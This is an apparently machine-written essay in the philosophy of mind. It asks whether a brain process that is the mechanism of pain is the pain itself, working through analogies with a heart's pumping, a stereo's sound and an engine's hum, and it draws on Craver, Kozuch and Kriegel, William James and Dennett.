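# Is the mechanism of a mental state the state itself?

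## What it means to be the mechanism of something

Neuroscientists look for the mechanisms of mental states, meaning what goes on in the brain when someone feels pain, sees red or recalls a face. Philosophers of mind also ask whether the mechanism of a pain is the pain itself or produces it, as a stereo produces sound without being sound. The answer matters for working out what else could feel pain, because someone who built the mechanism would still have to ask whether she had also built the pain.

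One argument for keeping the two apart runs as follows.

1. A mechanism of something is not that thing.
2. A certain brain process is the mechanism of pain.
3. So that brain process is not pain.
4. So a system that has the process is not thereby in pain.

Line 3 follows from the two premises above it. Line 4 does not follow, because a cause can produce its effect every time and still be a different thing from it. For example, the hot filament in an old light bulb is a different thing from the light it gives off, even though a filament at 2,500 °C always glows.

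Some philosophers hold a view of this kind about the mind, which Kozuch and Kriegel's *Correlation, causation, constitution* calls naturalistic dualism. On this view, experiences are something more than brain events, but basic laws of nature connect the two. These laws are plausibly causal, with the form "under conditions C, neural feature N causes phenomenal property P", where a phenomenal property is a way an experience feels. Someone who holds this view accepts that the brain process is not pain, but still expects every system with that process, in the right conditions, to be in pain.

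Line 4 still doesn't follow if "thereby" is read more strongly, to mean that having the process is not what being in pain consists in. Being vermilion is not the same as being red, since some red things are not vermilion, but whatever is vermilion is thereby red. (Kozuch and Kriegel offer a table's redness and its vermilion colour as a possibly imperfect analogy for the way brain processes might make up experiences.) To reach line 4, the argument needs another premise, either that the process could go on without the pain or at least that the process doesn't make it the case that anyone is in pain. That premise would need its own defence.

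### Mechanisms, experiences and the systems that have them

In the seventeenth century the word "mechanism" was associated with machines, and Descartes hoped to explain planets, blood and light by bodies in contact and motion. The sense that matters for the argument dates from around 2000, when a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists began using the word for what biologists and neuroscientists look for. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised to be "productive of regular changes". Other philosophers proposed rival definitions over the next few years. Many have since adopted a less demanding one, which appears in the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). On that definition, a mechanism is roughly a set of parts and activities organised so that together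 they are responsible for some phenomenon.

The change from "productive of" to "responsible for" matters here because producing something means making a product, while being responsible for something can mean either producing it or constituting it. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) includes both possibilities in its description of the mechanists' view, on which the system "brings about, or constitutes" the phenomenon.

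Under the definition, a mechanism's parts must be organised, unlike those of a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is just the sum of the masses of its grains, with a mantle clock, whose parts can't be swapped around at will. Every mechanism is also a mechanism *of* something, which determines what belongs in it. Blood flow in the brain rises during a mental task, but that alone doesn't mean the rise explains how the person performs the task. Someone who calls a process the mechanism of pain is claiming that it is relevant to pain in the right way, without specifying what that way is.

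An experience is a mental state that there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. To instantiate something is to be a real case of it, as a heated pan is a real case of being hot. A person with toothache instantiates being in pain. She is not herself a pain or any other state; pain is a state she is in. This distinction matters because the argument blurs it by moving from a process in line 3 to a system in line 4.

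- Is the process the state?
- Is the process enough for the state?
- Is a system that has the process in that state?

The process is sufficient for pain if it is the pain, and it may be sufficient even if it isn't, as the filament example shows. But even if the process is sufficient, a system can contain it without being in pain. A hospital ward with twenty suffering patients contains twenty instances of the process, yet the ward itself feels nothing. An account of pain therefore also has to identify which of the things containing the process is in pain: a patch of brain tissue, the whole brain, the person, or the ward.

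### Producing, underlying and maintaining

In their book on how biologists make discoveries, *In Search of Mechanisms*, Craver and Darden allow that a mechanism may produce, underlie or maintain a phenomenon.

A mechanism can produce, underlie or maintain a phenomenon. A coffee machine produces coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "produce" for causal sequences that end in a product or result, as when a virus produces symptoms. The wheels and spring of a mantle clock underlie its keeping time. In such cases, the phenomenon is something the whole mechanism does or can do. The encyclopedia's examples are working memory and the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. A thermostat and a boiler maintain the warmth of a living room, much as the body's regulating systems keep its temperature within narrow bounds.

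The premise that a mechanism is never the thing it is a mechanism of seems indisputable for the coffee machine. The machine and the coffee are separate objects, so you can throw out the machine and keep the coffee.

It is much less clear that a clock's timekeeping is distinct from its mechanism. Suppose someone describes every wheel in the clock, how each one turns, how its teeth push the next, and how the last wheel moves the hands at the right speed. It would be odd to reply that the timekeeping is something else, which the wheels produce. Perhaps a careful philosopher can find a sense in which the timekeeping differs from the organised turning of the parts, but she would have to argue for it.

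A mechanism that maintains a phenomenon may or may not be distinct from it. A boiler in the cellar keeps the living room warm by producing heat to replace what leaks out, so the mechanism is plainly distinct from the warmth. The stones of an arch hold it up by pressing against one another, but their pressing against one another in that curve doesn't seem separate from the arch's standing.

The premise is obvious only for mechanisms that produce something. It probably sounds like a truism about all mechanisms because people tend to picture a mechanism as something that produces an output. *Craver on mechanisms methodology* (2014), a commentary on Craver and Darden's book, describes production as the most common way of thinking about mechanisms.

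The same machine can also stand in more than one of these relations, depending on which phenomenon one names. A coffee machine produces coffee, while the heating and pumping inside it underlie its *brewing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can often translate one way of talking into another, since a product has a production and the production has an underlying mechanism, but it warns that mixing them causes confusion. The argument about pain is open to this confusion. If "mechanism" means something that produces, the first premise is true, but the second is then the strong claim that pain stands to the brain as coffee, rather than brewing, stands to the machine. No neuroscientist has established that by finding the process responsible for pain. If "mechanism" has the thinner meaning, neuroscience may well be able to show that the second premise is true, but the first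 is then in doubt.

Ordinary "why" questions are ambiguous in the same way. Ylikoski's example in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared* is "Why is the glass fragile?" Someone who asks this may want to know what process made the glass fragile, or what makes it fragile now, which is a matter of its molecules and the bonds between them. Answering one question does not answer the other. "Why is she in pain?" has the same two readings. "Because she touched the stove" gives a cause. "Because such-and-such is going on in her brain" could give a nearer cause or explain what her being in pain consists in, since "because" can introduce either kind of answer.

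The mind itself is sometimes called a mechanism. In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, Crane finds it overwhelmingly plausible that the mind is "a causal mechanism which has its effects in behaviour". This is consistent with the first premise, since a mechanism of behaviour need not be the behaviour. But it counts against reading the premise to mean that mental things and mechanisms belong to separate categories, because a pain, for example, could be part of the mechanism of a wince.

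### Causing, constituting, realising and being the same thing

To sort these cases out one needs four relations.

*Causing*, or producing, is bringing about something distinct from the cause. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, quote the metaphysician David Lewis, who required that cause and effect not overlap and that neither imply the other. My speaking a whole sentence does not cause my speaking its first half, because the two overlap even though they are not identical. In Craver and Bechtel's own example, light changes the shape of rhodopsin, a pigment molecule in the retina's rod cells, and that change causes the cell's electrical signal. But scientists do not regard the shape change as a cause of signal transduction, the whole conversion of light into nerve signals, because it is one stage of that conversion.

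To *constitute* something is to make it up while it exists, as a clock's moving parts make up its running. Ylikoski notes that nothing constitutes itself and that constitution runs in only one direction, from the parts and their organisation to what the system can do. Metaphysicians often illustrate constitution with a lump of clay and the statue formed from it.

To *realise* a state is to fill the causal role that defines it. Suppose "valve-closer" means whatever shuts the valve. In one machine a steel spring shuts it, and in another a falling weight does. The spring realises the valve-closer in its machine, but being a valve-closer is not the same as being a spring.

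If A and B are *identical*, they are one and the same thing, so whatever is true of A is true of B. For example, Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so wherever Twain was, Clemens was too.

Kozuch and Kriegel turn three of these into rival hypotheses: the way an experience feels is identical to some neural property, or neural properties constitute it, or neural properties cause it. They treat constitution as a closer relation than causation but a looser one than identity, and admit that it seems at first the most mysterious of the three. *Constitution, realization and identity* reports that philosophers disagree about how best to understand constitution, and even more about realisation.

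Ylikoski argues that a capacity that many kinds of object share is not identical to the organised parts that constitute it. Suppose that one object is fragile because of molecular structure A and another because of a different structure B. If fragility were identical to both A and B, then A and B would be the same structure, which they are not. Ylikoski concludes that fragility is identical to neither. But he allows that we could identify all the capacities of one particular object at one time with its parts and their organisation. *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* goes further. It takes the relation between a statue and its clay as the model for particular mental events and the physical events that realise them, and holds, against most who use that model, that constitution is identity.

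Three tests help to tell the relations apart: whether there is a time gap between the two things, whether one can exist without the other, and whether one can change while the other stays the same.

| Relation | Time gap? | Can one exist without the other? | Can one change while the other stays as it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Usually | Yes in principle, though a law of nature may always join them | Yes: one can often alter the effect and leave the cause alone |
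| Constituting | No | The parts can exist without the whole, but not in that organisation and activity | The whole cannot change unless some part or its arrangement does |
| Realising | No | Something else could fill the same role | Yes: one can swap what fills the role while the role stays filled |
| Identity | No | No | No |

The test of change draws on an observation by Craver and Bechtel. Causes mostly work one way. The height of the sun fixes the length of a shadow, but changing the shadow's length doesn't move the sun. In a mechanism, by contrast, a change in the parts shows up as a change in the whole, and a change in the whole is also a change in at least some of the parts. Craver and Bechtel call the relation symmetrical in this sense. That is compatible with Ylikoski's description of it as asymmetrical, which means that the whole is made of the parts and not the reverse.

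None of the tests is foolproof. A bowling ball resting on a cushion sustains the hollow under it at that same moment, so a cause can apparently act without delay, and the absence of a delay doesn't prove constitution. A delay may not rule out constitution either. *Diachronic Constitution* reports the standard assumption that constitution holds at a moment while causation unfolds over time, and its title names the alternative, that constitution can also be spread over time. Craver and Bechtel concede that their arguments are not decisive. Wilson (2020) argues in *Classifying Dependencies* that six of the most obvious criteria fail to separate causation from grounding, the general relation by which some facts hold in virtue of others. The tests are still useful evidence, especially when all three give the same result.

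### A heart and its pumping

The heart is a good test case because no theory of mind depends on it. In each beat, a patch of pacemaker cells fires, an electrical wave spreads through the muscle, the upper chambers squeeze and then the lower ones, and valves open and shut so that blood flows one way.

Three tests show that the heartbeat causes the pulse at the wrist and is distinct from it. First, the pulse arrives a fraction of a second after the heart contracts. Second, the beat can exist without the pulse, since a tight cuff around the upper arm stops the pulse at the wrist while the heart keeps beating. Third, the cuff changes the pulse but leaves the heartbeat much as it was.

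Once the heart's chambers have squeezed, the valves have worked and the blood has moved through, the heart has pumped. Nobody could stop the pumping and leave all of that going, and anyone who speeds up the pumping speeds up something that the parts do. The tests therefore suggest that the organised activity of everything involved constitutes the pumping rather than causes it.

That result, however, depends on what one counts as part of the mechanism. The squeeze of the muscle does *cause* the blood to flow, and a heart removed from the body can beat for a while in a dish without pumping any blood. If the mechanism includes only the muscle, then it can exist without the pumping, and the pumping starts to look like something the muscle produces. If it also includes the blood and its movement, the pumping no longer looks like a separate product. Before concluding that a pain is distinct from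 a brain process, one would want to know that no part of the process had been left out.

Thinking in terms of mechanisms also makes it easier to understand claims about causation between parts and wholes. When a shot of adrenaline makes the heart pump faster, Craver and Bechtel would separate the causal part of the process from the constitutive part. The adrenaline causes the pacemaker cells to fire faster, which causes the muscle to squeeze more often. These changes in the parts make up the heart's faster pumping rather than causing it. Craver and Bechtel call such cases mechanistically mediated effects. The same analysis applies from whole to part. When a woman runs for a bus, her heart works harder and cells in its walls burn more oxygen, but the whole heart need not exert a force on its own cells.

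Realising comes in when we describe the heart by its job. Say that a patient has a *circulator* if something in the system drives her blood round. In most people, muscle fills that role. During some operations a machine fills it, so the surgeon can stop the heart while the patient still has a circulator. On Goff's account, which Lewtas (2014) takes up in *What New Wave Materialists Can't Say*, the ordinary concept of a human heart reveals that it pumps blood, but not which cells it consists of or how they are arranged. A person can know the role without knowing what fills it.

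The remaining question is whether this heart's pumping at noon is identical to the organised activity going on in and around it at noon, or only constituted by it. The tests do not decide this, because on both views there will be no gap between the two and no way to separate them. A defender of mere constitution will say that this very pumping could have gone on with one muscle cell fewer, whereas that exact collection of activities could not. A defender of identity can answer that it would then have been a slightly different pumping. Examining the heart would not settle the dispute, but it matters less for line 4 of the argument than one might expect. On either view, anyone who builds a heart with all of that activity going on in it has built a heart that pumps, and doesn't have to add the pumping afterwards.

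The tests are harder to run on pain because nobody can observe a pain and a brain process side by side and compare their timing. However, experimenters do have a version of the test of change, in which they alter a part and observe the whole, then do the reverse.

### Three positions and three kinds of copy

Lewtas defines physicalism as the view that everything concrete is either a basic physical entity or nothing over and above basic physical entities. Dualism here means the view that experiences are something over and above the physical. Functionalism is the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing, complaint and avoidance.

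Scientists and philosophers apply these labels differently to the claim that the brain causes experience. Kozuch and Kriegel observe that scientists tend to count consciousness as physical once they can fit it into the ordinary system of natural laws, whereas philosophers call it dualism to say that experience depends on the brain *only* through a law of nature. So a neuroscientist who says that the brain causes pain may consider herself a materialist while a philosopher classes her as a dualist. She can reject that classification, because the effect of a physical process can also be physical. Coffee is as physical as the machine that makes it, and a pain that one brain process produces could be a later brain process. Even if line 3 of the argument is true of some particular process, it does not follow that pain is not physical.

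The most useful difference between the positions is over what would happen if someone copied the process, but "copy" can mean several things. A *physical copy* is a second system of the same materials in the same arrangement, doing the same things, such as another beating heart of living muscle with blood in it. A *functional copy* is a system of other materials whose parts have the same pattern of causes and effects. A machine that moves blood with a single spinning rotor does the heart's job but is not a functional copy, because it has no parts that correspond to the pacemaker cells or to the chambers that squeeze in turn. A *simulation* is a computation whose states represent the states of another system and are updated by a model of its behaviour. In a simulated heart, some numbers represent pressures and others muscle tension, and a program calculates the next numbers from the present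 ones.

If someone copies the complete process, a physicalist expects the physical copy of a person in pain to be in pain too. So does a dualist who believes that fixed laws connect brain events to experiences, at least in a world where those laws hold. This is another reason not to infer "the copy is not in pain" directly from "the process is not pain". A functionalist also expects the functional copy to be in pain, provided that it reproduces the pattern of causes that defines the state, but a physicalist who thinks that pain is a particular kind of tissue activity does not. The simulation is a harder case. A simulated heart pumps no blood, but physicalists disagree about whether a simulated brain would likewise lack pain.

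## The comparison with a stereo and the sound it makes

A stereo's sound is much easier to distinguish from the stereo than the heart's pumping is from what the heart's parts do. This makes the stereo an attractive model for anyone who thinks that the brain produces experience and is distinct from it.

### From the recording to the room

Suppose a disc holds a recording of one steady note, the A that orchestras tune to, at 440 cycles a second. The player reads the pattern on the disc and turns it into an electrical signal, a voltage that rises and falls 440 times a second. An amplifier boosts the signal and sends a current through the voice coil, a small coil of wire on the back of the loudspeaker's cone. The coil sits in the field of a magnet, which pushes on it with a force

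F = B × L × i

where B is the strength of the field, L is the length of wire in the field and i is the current. B and L hardly change while the music plays, so the force follows the current. When the current reverses, the force reverses too, and the coil goes back and forth 440 times a second, taking the cone with it.

The cone squeezes the air in front of it as it moves forward and thins that air as it moves back. Each layer of air pushes on the next, and the resulting pressure wave crosses the room at about 340 metres a second, while the air itself stays more or less where it was.

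The wave passes all the tests for being an effect distinct from its cause. It reaches a listener three metres away about nine thousandths of a second after the cone has moved. If someone puts the loudspeaker in a jar and pumps out the air, the cone goes on moving but no wave leaves it. An oboe, meanwhile, can fill the room with the same A when there is no stereo in the house. Heavy curtains soak up the high notes, a bare wall throws them back and an open window lets some of the sound out into the street, while the coil and cone go on moving much as before. (The air does push back on the cone a little, as one would expect of two things that act on each other.)

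With the heart, the result depended on whether the blood counted as part of the mechanism. The ordinary boundary of a stereo is the surface of the speaker cone, and it is much less arbitrary than any boundary anyone has drawn around the mechanism of pain. If the air in the room also counted as part of the stereo, the stereo would get a new part whenever its owner moved it to another room.

Suppose a pain is related to a brain process as the sound wave is related to the speaker's moving cone. Then the pain is something besides the brain process, and we can ask where it is, what carries it and how to detect it. The sound wave is in the room, and air carries it. Pumping out the air would stop it, and a microphone by the far wall can pick it up without any connection to the stereo. Nobody has comparable answers for pain. No neurologist can identify a medium outside the brain process that pain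 travels through, and no instrument detects a pain except through the sufferer's body, brain or report.

This doesn't refute the comparison. People heard sounds long before anyone knew about pressure waves, and perhaps we are in the same position with experience. But anyone who uses the comparison is claiming more than that pain depends on the brain. They are also claiming that pain is something further, beyond the brain's mechanism, and they need to give some account of what it is.

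### Thought as a secretion

An older comparison of the same type likens the brain to a gland. In *Human Immortality* (1898), the American psychologist and philosopher William James quotes Pierre Cabanis, a French physician who died in 1808. Cabanis describes the brain as an organ that produces thought, just as the stomach and intestines carry out digestion and the liver filters bile. He says impressions enter the brain as food enters the stomach and come out as ideas, and he concludes that the brain "performs organically the secretion of thought".

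The zoologist Carl Vogt gave the idea its notorious form in *Physiologische Briefe für Gebildete aller Stände* (1845–1847), a set of letters on physiology for educated readers. He calls the activities of the soul "only the functions of the cerebral substance" and then, apologising for putting it coarsely, adds that thought is to the brain roughly what bile is to the liver and urine to the kidney. Today in Science History's *Cerebral Quotes* has a version of the remark from a French biography of 1896. Vogt was arguing against the idea of an independent soul that plays on the brain as a musician plays on an instrument.

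Cabanis and Vogt both confused what an organ does with what it produces, a distinction illustrated by the coffee machine. Digestion is something the stomach and intestines do, while bile is a product that a surgeon can drain into a bottle. Cabanis put the two side by side as if they were the same kind of thing. Vogt called thought a function of the brain, which made it sound like digestion, but in the same sentence he compared it to bile.

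Büchner, a fellow materialist, agreed with Vogt that there is no thought without a brain but found the comparison with bile and urine badly chosen. In *Force and Matter*, which James cites in an 1891 edition, he argued that we can see, touch and weigh these substances, and that the body discards them. He held that thinking is an activity of materials that the brain combines in a particular way. He granted that the brain also gives off heat and contains a little fluid, but he thought these were no more its main function than making steam is the main function of a steam engine.

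Büchner's preferred comparisons were with a clock that shows the hours and an engine that performs work. He also approved of Voltaire's comparison of the mind to a nightingale's song, which lasts as long as the living machine that produces it. At the head of the same chapter he printed a remark by the anatomist Huschke that thought is related to electrical vibrations in the brain's fibres as sound is to the vibrations of elastic fluids. Sound was therefore already being used in two ways. Voltaire's song leaves the bird, much as the wave leaves the loudspeaker, whereas Huschke's sound, on a natural reading, seems to be the vibrations themselves.

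In *Principles of Psychology* (1890), James also objected to comparing thought to a gland's secretion. He called it a "lame analogy" because the chemicals the brain pours into the blood are what correspond to bile and urine. Nothing in the liver or the kidneys corresponds to the stream of thought that goes on at the same time.

### Producing, permitting and transmitting

James's 1898 lecture was about life after death. Many scientists of his day reasoned that thought is a function of the brain, so thought must stop when the brain does. James accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion followed, because "function" can mean several things.

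- A kettle has a *productive* function with respect to steam. It makes the steam, and without the kettle there would be none.
- The trigger of a crossbow has a *permissive* function. It removes whatever is holding the string, and the bow springs back by itself.
- Coloured glass has a *transmissive* function. It lets through some of the light that falls on it and stops the rest, but the light comes from elsewhere. The keys of an organ also work this way. They let air out of the wind chest through one pipe or another and do not make the air.

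If the brain transmits consciousness, a blow to the head could dim or distort what comes through, and death could cut it off from this world, without destroying its source. Similarly, someone who damages a radio's circuits can garble or silence the programme, and might wrongly conclude that the radio was composing it.

James pointed out that the observations of his time showed only that brain activity and consciousness vary together. Production and transmission are both hypotheses added to that fact, and he thought neither gave any idea of how the process might work. He was right about this, and it counts against quickly inferring the stereo comparison from brain injuries. His case for transmission was much weaker, because it relied on reports of mediums, apparitions and miraculous cures, which few psychologists would now accept as evidence.

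He also pointed out that we have some insight into how a kettle makes steam, because the water and the steam are both molecules in motion, and only the motion changes. Consciousness seemed to him so different in nature from brain activity that its production by the brain looked like a miracle. A stereo is like the kettle, because at every step, from the coil to the cone to the air, one physical thing moves another. The stereo therefore illustrates well how something can be distinct from its cause, but it doesn't help us understand how a brain could give rise to something of a different kind.

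James's list of production, permission and transmission leaves out cases like digestion, where the function is what the organ does. In his examples, steam is a different thing from the kettle, as the arrow is from the trigger and light is from the glass. Choosing among his three options therefore assumes that there are two things to connect. James knew this, and explains in a note to the lecture that he adopted "the ordinary dualistic point of view", on which feelings are made of one kind of stuff and physical facts of another, because the objection he was answering took that view for granted.

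### What a sound is and where it is

A stereo makes sound and is not itself sound, but this is no more informative than saying that a brain is not a pain. The useful comparison is between the sound and what happens inside the stereo. Whether those are distinct depends on what a sound is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sounds* sets out how acoustics supports the view that sounds are waves in the air or some other medium. High notes correspond to high frequencies and loud ones to large amplitudes. The view also explains why a train's whistle drops in pitch as the train passes, since the train's motion changes the waves that reach the listener.

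But waves don't behave quite as sounds seem to. A wave spreads out in all directions from a trumpet, whereas the listener hears the sound as located at the trumpet. The wave also weakens as it travels, yet a loud sound heard from a distance is still a loud sound. A loud trumpet far away and a soft one nearby can produce waves of the same amplitude at the ear, although the sounds are plainly different. If sounds are waves, then hearing constantly misleads us about some of their basic features. This counts against the wave theory but hardly refutes it, since nothing guarantees that our ears reveal what sounds are.

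Casati and Dokic, whose view the encyclopedia describes, avoid this problem by locating sounds in the objects that make them. On their view, a sound is the event of an object vibrating, and the air only carries information about it to the ear. The obvious objection appears in a dialogue by George Berkeley, where the character Hylas points out that a bell makes no sound in a jar without air and infers that the sound must be in the air.

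The encyclopedia answers with a thought experiment. A tuning fork whose note fades over twenty seconds is in a jar that loses its air the instant the lid closes and regains it the instant the lid opens. Someone opens or closes the lid every second. According to the encyclopedia, you will seem to hear one fading sound that the jar keeps hiding and revealing, rather than ten separate sounds, each fainter than the last. The jar is like a lamp switched on and off, which reveals an object that keeps its colour in the dark.

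Someone who thinks sounds are waves could reply that this is an illusion, like the one that makes a row of bulbs flashing in turn look like a single moving light. The encyclopedia responds that psychologists have a good explanation of the bulbs, while the only reason to call the tuning fork an illusion is a prior belief that sounds need air. That may be right, but how the sound seems to a listener is still fairly weak evidence about what it is. Stereos are an awkward case because two loudspeakers can make a singer seem to stand midway between them, where nothing is vibrating except air. Casati and Dokic would have to treat this as a mistake about location, much as the encyclopedia treats echoes, which it compares to seeing something in a mirror and misjudging where it is.

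O'Callaghan's view falls between the other two. He holds that a sound is the event in which a vibrating object disturbs the medium around it, and that the waves are effects of that event. On this view, a vacuum has no sound because there is nothing to disturb, but the sound still happens at the trumpet and does not travel across the room.

| What a sound is | Where the stereo's sound is | With the loudspeaker in a vacuum | What experience would be, if it were like sound |
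|---|---|---|---|
| A wave in the medium | In the air of the room | There is no sound | A separate product of the brain process |
| A vibration of the object | In the cone | The sound goes on and nobody can hear it | Part of what the brain does |
| An object's disturbing a medium | Where the cone meets the air | There is no sound | Something the brain does together with something else |

If Casati and Dokic are right, the comparison loses its force, because the last stage of the process in the machine *is* the sound. A person who wants to keep experience apart from the brain can reply that she meant the wave, whether or not it counts as the sound. That is fair, because the wave is a separate product on all three theories. But the cone's vibration is just as real as the wave, and it is not something extra that the moving cone produces. The stereo therefore contains a model of each answer to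 the question about pain, and we can't tell from the stereo which model fits.

### Sound as a wave and sound as heard

The word "sound" has another ambiguity. It can mean something physical, which could go on in an empty room, or what a listener's experience is like. These are different things, because waves above about 20,000 cycles a second have the same physical nature as audible ones but nobody hears them, and some physically different waves are indistinguishable to the ear.

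The comparison works only if "sound" has its physical meaning. A few philosophers have identified sounds with sensations in the hearer. In that sense, a stereo makes sound only with the help of a listener's ears and brain, and a full account of how it does so would have to include the relation between brain and experience, which the comparison was supposed to clarify.

The lack of a blaring trumpet inside the skull does not show that a heard sound must exist somewhere outside the brain process, though the same ambiguity can make it seem so. *What We Hear* (Leddington, 2014) discusses a psychology textbook that calls hearing indirect because electrical signals in the nervous system create the experience of sound. One might conclude that we directly hear only neural activity, but Leddington finds this wildly implausible and notes that neural activity is "pretty quiet". He diagnoses a confusion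 between what a brain state represents and the state that represents it. A pattern of nerve signals need not be loud to represent a loud trumpet, just as the word "loud" on a page makes no noise.

### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) argues in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* that the brain has no equivalent of a loudspeaker. He thought that many people look for one without noticing.

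His argument starts with transduction, which means turning a signal in one medium into a signal in another, as a microphone turns pressure into voltage. The rods and cones of the eye turn light into trains of electrical pulses in the optic nerve. Hair cells in the ear do the same with pressure waves, and other receptors with heat, touch and smells. From then on, the signals are all pulses, and those from the eye look much like those from the ear. Because seeing and hearing feel so different, we are tempted to suppose that the brain turns the pulses back into private, inner colours and sounds, as a television turns a signal back into a picture.

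Dennett denies that this second transduction takes place. The brain compares, combines and reworks the pulses, but it turns them into something else only when they drive muscles, release hormones and so on. He allows that the brain also converts signals between voltages and chemicals, but neither is the medium people have in mind when they think of an inner picture. An inner medium would also create a new problem, because people talk about their experiences and act on them, and both depend on nerve signals. A third transduction would therefore have to turn the inner colours and sounds back into pulses.

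Dennett then tries to explain why the inner medium seems unavoidable. If Stone Age hunters watched a film and then examined the reel, they would find little coloured pictures on it and might feel that they understood. A DVD would baffle them, because they would find no colours or sounds on the disc, and they might think it was magic. They would need to learn that a pattern can stand for a colour without being coloured. Dennett believes that people who insist on an inner medium are making the hunters' mistake.

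A DVD needs a player with a screen and loudspeakers because people have to watch it. Dennett's next example, an armed drone, has no viewer. The drone films the ground and checks each frame for red crosses so that it won't fire on ambulances. It doesn't need a screen on board, because it can directly search the digits that encode each frame. Similarly, he says, a tune running through someone's head needs a series of brain states that specifies the pitch and timbre of the notes, more or less in time with the tune, but it doesn't need anything to play them.

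Some people have openly defended the view that Dennett attacks, which is that consciousness is a physical medium in the brain and information becomes conscious when it enters that medium. In an earlier reply to his critics, Dennett credits Bruce Mangan with a very clear statement of this view. Dennett holds instead that a content becomes conscious by winning enough influence on memory, speech and action, much as a person can become famous without being inducted into a hall of fame. On his view, a content with that much influence needs no further step to become conscious.

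The objection is strong against views like Mangan's and against anyone who takes the stereo comparison literally. Neuroscientists can follow signals from the eye through the brain to the muscles, and they have found no stage where the signals turn into an inner picture.

A dualist can reply that the product is not a physical medium, so she never expected anyone to find it among the pulses. The basic laws that naturalistic dualists believe in could connect pulses directly with experiences, without anything like a screen or a loudspeaker in between. She can also use the drone example to support her own view. The drone detects red crosses, but few people believe that it sees red. The example therefore seems to show that a system can detect colours without experiencing them, and we want to explain how we differ from such a system.

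Dennett expected dualists to resist, though he thought their real question was "What else could it be?" Part of his answer is that our certainty about inner colours is itself a judgement, and that a pattern of pulses could cause this judgement even if there were no inner colours. Someone who is sure that she has a red afterimage will say that this leaves out what she is sure of. The two sides seem to disagree about what needs explaining, and examples with drones and discs are unlikely to persuade either side.

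The dualist's reply protects her view but does little to support the comparison with a stereo. The comparison was helpful because the sound had a place, a carrier and a speed, so one could see how it was distinct from the machine. If experience has no carrier, and perhaps no place, all that remains of the comparison is the disputed claim that one thing causes another and is distinct from it. She also still has to account for the third transduction. Either experiences act on the brain, in which case she needs to say where, or they are by-products that do nothing, in which case it is strange that we talk about them so much.

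Dennett's argument is compatible with the view that a pain is real and is something the brain does. On that view, a pain would be like the vibrating of the speaker cone and would require no second transduction.

### Copying a stereo

An exact physical copy of a stereo makes the same sound when it plays the same disc, as long as there is air around it. A dualist who expects a physical copy of a person in pain to be in pain would likewise have to add that whatever plays the role of the air is present for the copy too. Anyone can check whether a stereo has air around it, but no one would know what to check for with a brain.

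A functional copy is less straightforward. An engineer might replace the magnet and coil with a crystal that bends when a voltage changes, and the paper cone with a plastic one. The stereo would still play music, because the new parts would push the air as the old ones did. She could also build the stereo from water pipes, with pressures in place of voltages and a float in place of the cone, and run it a thousand times more slowly. Each part would affect its neighbours in the same pattern as in the original, but the float would rise and fall about once every two seconds, too slowly for anyone to hear. Whether this is a functional copy depends on whether the pattern has to include what the cone does to the air, and how fast. We know that the effect on the air and its speed matter for a stereo because we know what sound is. On the stereo model of experience, someone building a functional copy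 of a brain would have to know which of the brain's effects produced the pain.

A simulation of a stereo uses numbers to represent the current in the coil, the position of the cone and the air pressure at thousands of points in an imaginary room. An engineer could use it to find out how loud the bass would be on the sofa, but none of that bass would be heard in the real room. This is true on every physical theory of sound in the table, because no cone vibrates at the calculated frequency, nothing disturbs the air at that frequency and no wave of that frequency crosses the room. The simulation lacks the sound whether sound is something the machine produces or part of what the machine does.

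Someone could also connect the simulation to a loudspeaker. A converter would turn the calculated voltages into real ones, an amplifier would boost them, and the loudspeaker would play the music. The loudspeaker, not the simulation, would make the sound. The computer would replace the disc player, which also turns stored numbers into a voltage.

If experience were like the sound wave, a computer simulating a brain would need an equivalent of a loudspeaker, and nobody knows what that would be. A robot body isn't an obvious candidate, because it would give the computer limbs and a voice, but a person can be in pain while lying still and silent. If Dennett is right, the brain has no such part, so there is none to add to the computer. Even then, it would not follow that the simulated brain has experiences. The vibration of a loudspeaker cone isn't a separate product of the stereo, yet a simulated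 stereo lacks that vibration as well as the sound.

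## The comparison with the hum of an engine

A car engine hums, but it has no part just for humming. A mechanic who took it apart would find no piece that makes the hum by itself, and nobody on the assembly line installs the hum separately. Yet every engine of the same build will hum when running at the same speed.

People who compare experience with a hum think that, similarly, no nerve cell is in pain and pain needs no further ingredient, but anyone whose brain has the right parts doing the right things will be in pain. The comparison suits someone who accepts Dennett's point that the brain has no loudspeaker but also thinks pains are real.

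### How the parts fix the note

Anyone can work out the note from the engine's build and speed. In a four-stroke engine, each piston draws in fuel and air, squeezes them, goes down again as they burn, and pushes out the exhaust. Those four strokes take two turns of the crankshaft, the shaft that the pistons drive, so each cylinder fires once every two turns. An engine with c cylinders that turns N times a minute therefore fires

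f = (N / 60) × (c / 2)

times a second. For four cylinders at 3,000 turns a minute, that is 50 × 2 = 100. Each firing jolts the engine and ends in a puff of exhaust, and 100 evenly spaced jolts and puffs a second give a main note of 100 Hz (cycles a second), close to the G on the bottom line of the bass stave. Because the jolts are sharp, fainter notes sound above it at 200 Hz, 300 Hz and so on.

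Each cylinder fires 25 times a second, and the engine reaches 100 only because the four fire in turn. If one spark plug fails, three jolts and a gap repeat 25 times a second, and the hum becomes a rough burble. If all four cylinders fired at once, there would be 25 bigger jolts a second, and the main note would drop by two octaves. The note therefore depends on how the parts work together as well as on what they are. An eight-cylinder engine at 1,500 turns a minute can produce the same note, since it also fires 100 times a second.

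It takes far more calculation to predict how loud the hum will be, or to explain why one engine growls and another purrs. The sound depends on such things as the shape of the exhaust and the stiffness of the block, the heavy casting that holds the cylinders. But engineers can work this out from mechanics and acoustics, without a further law of nature that engines hum.

### A property that no part has

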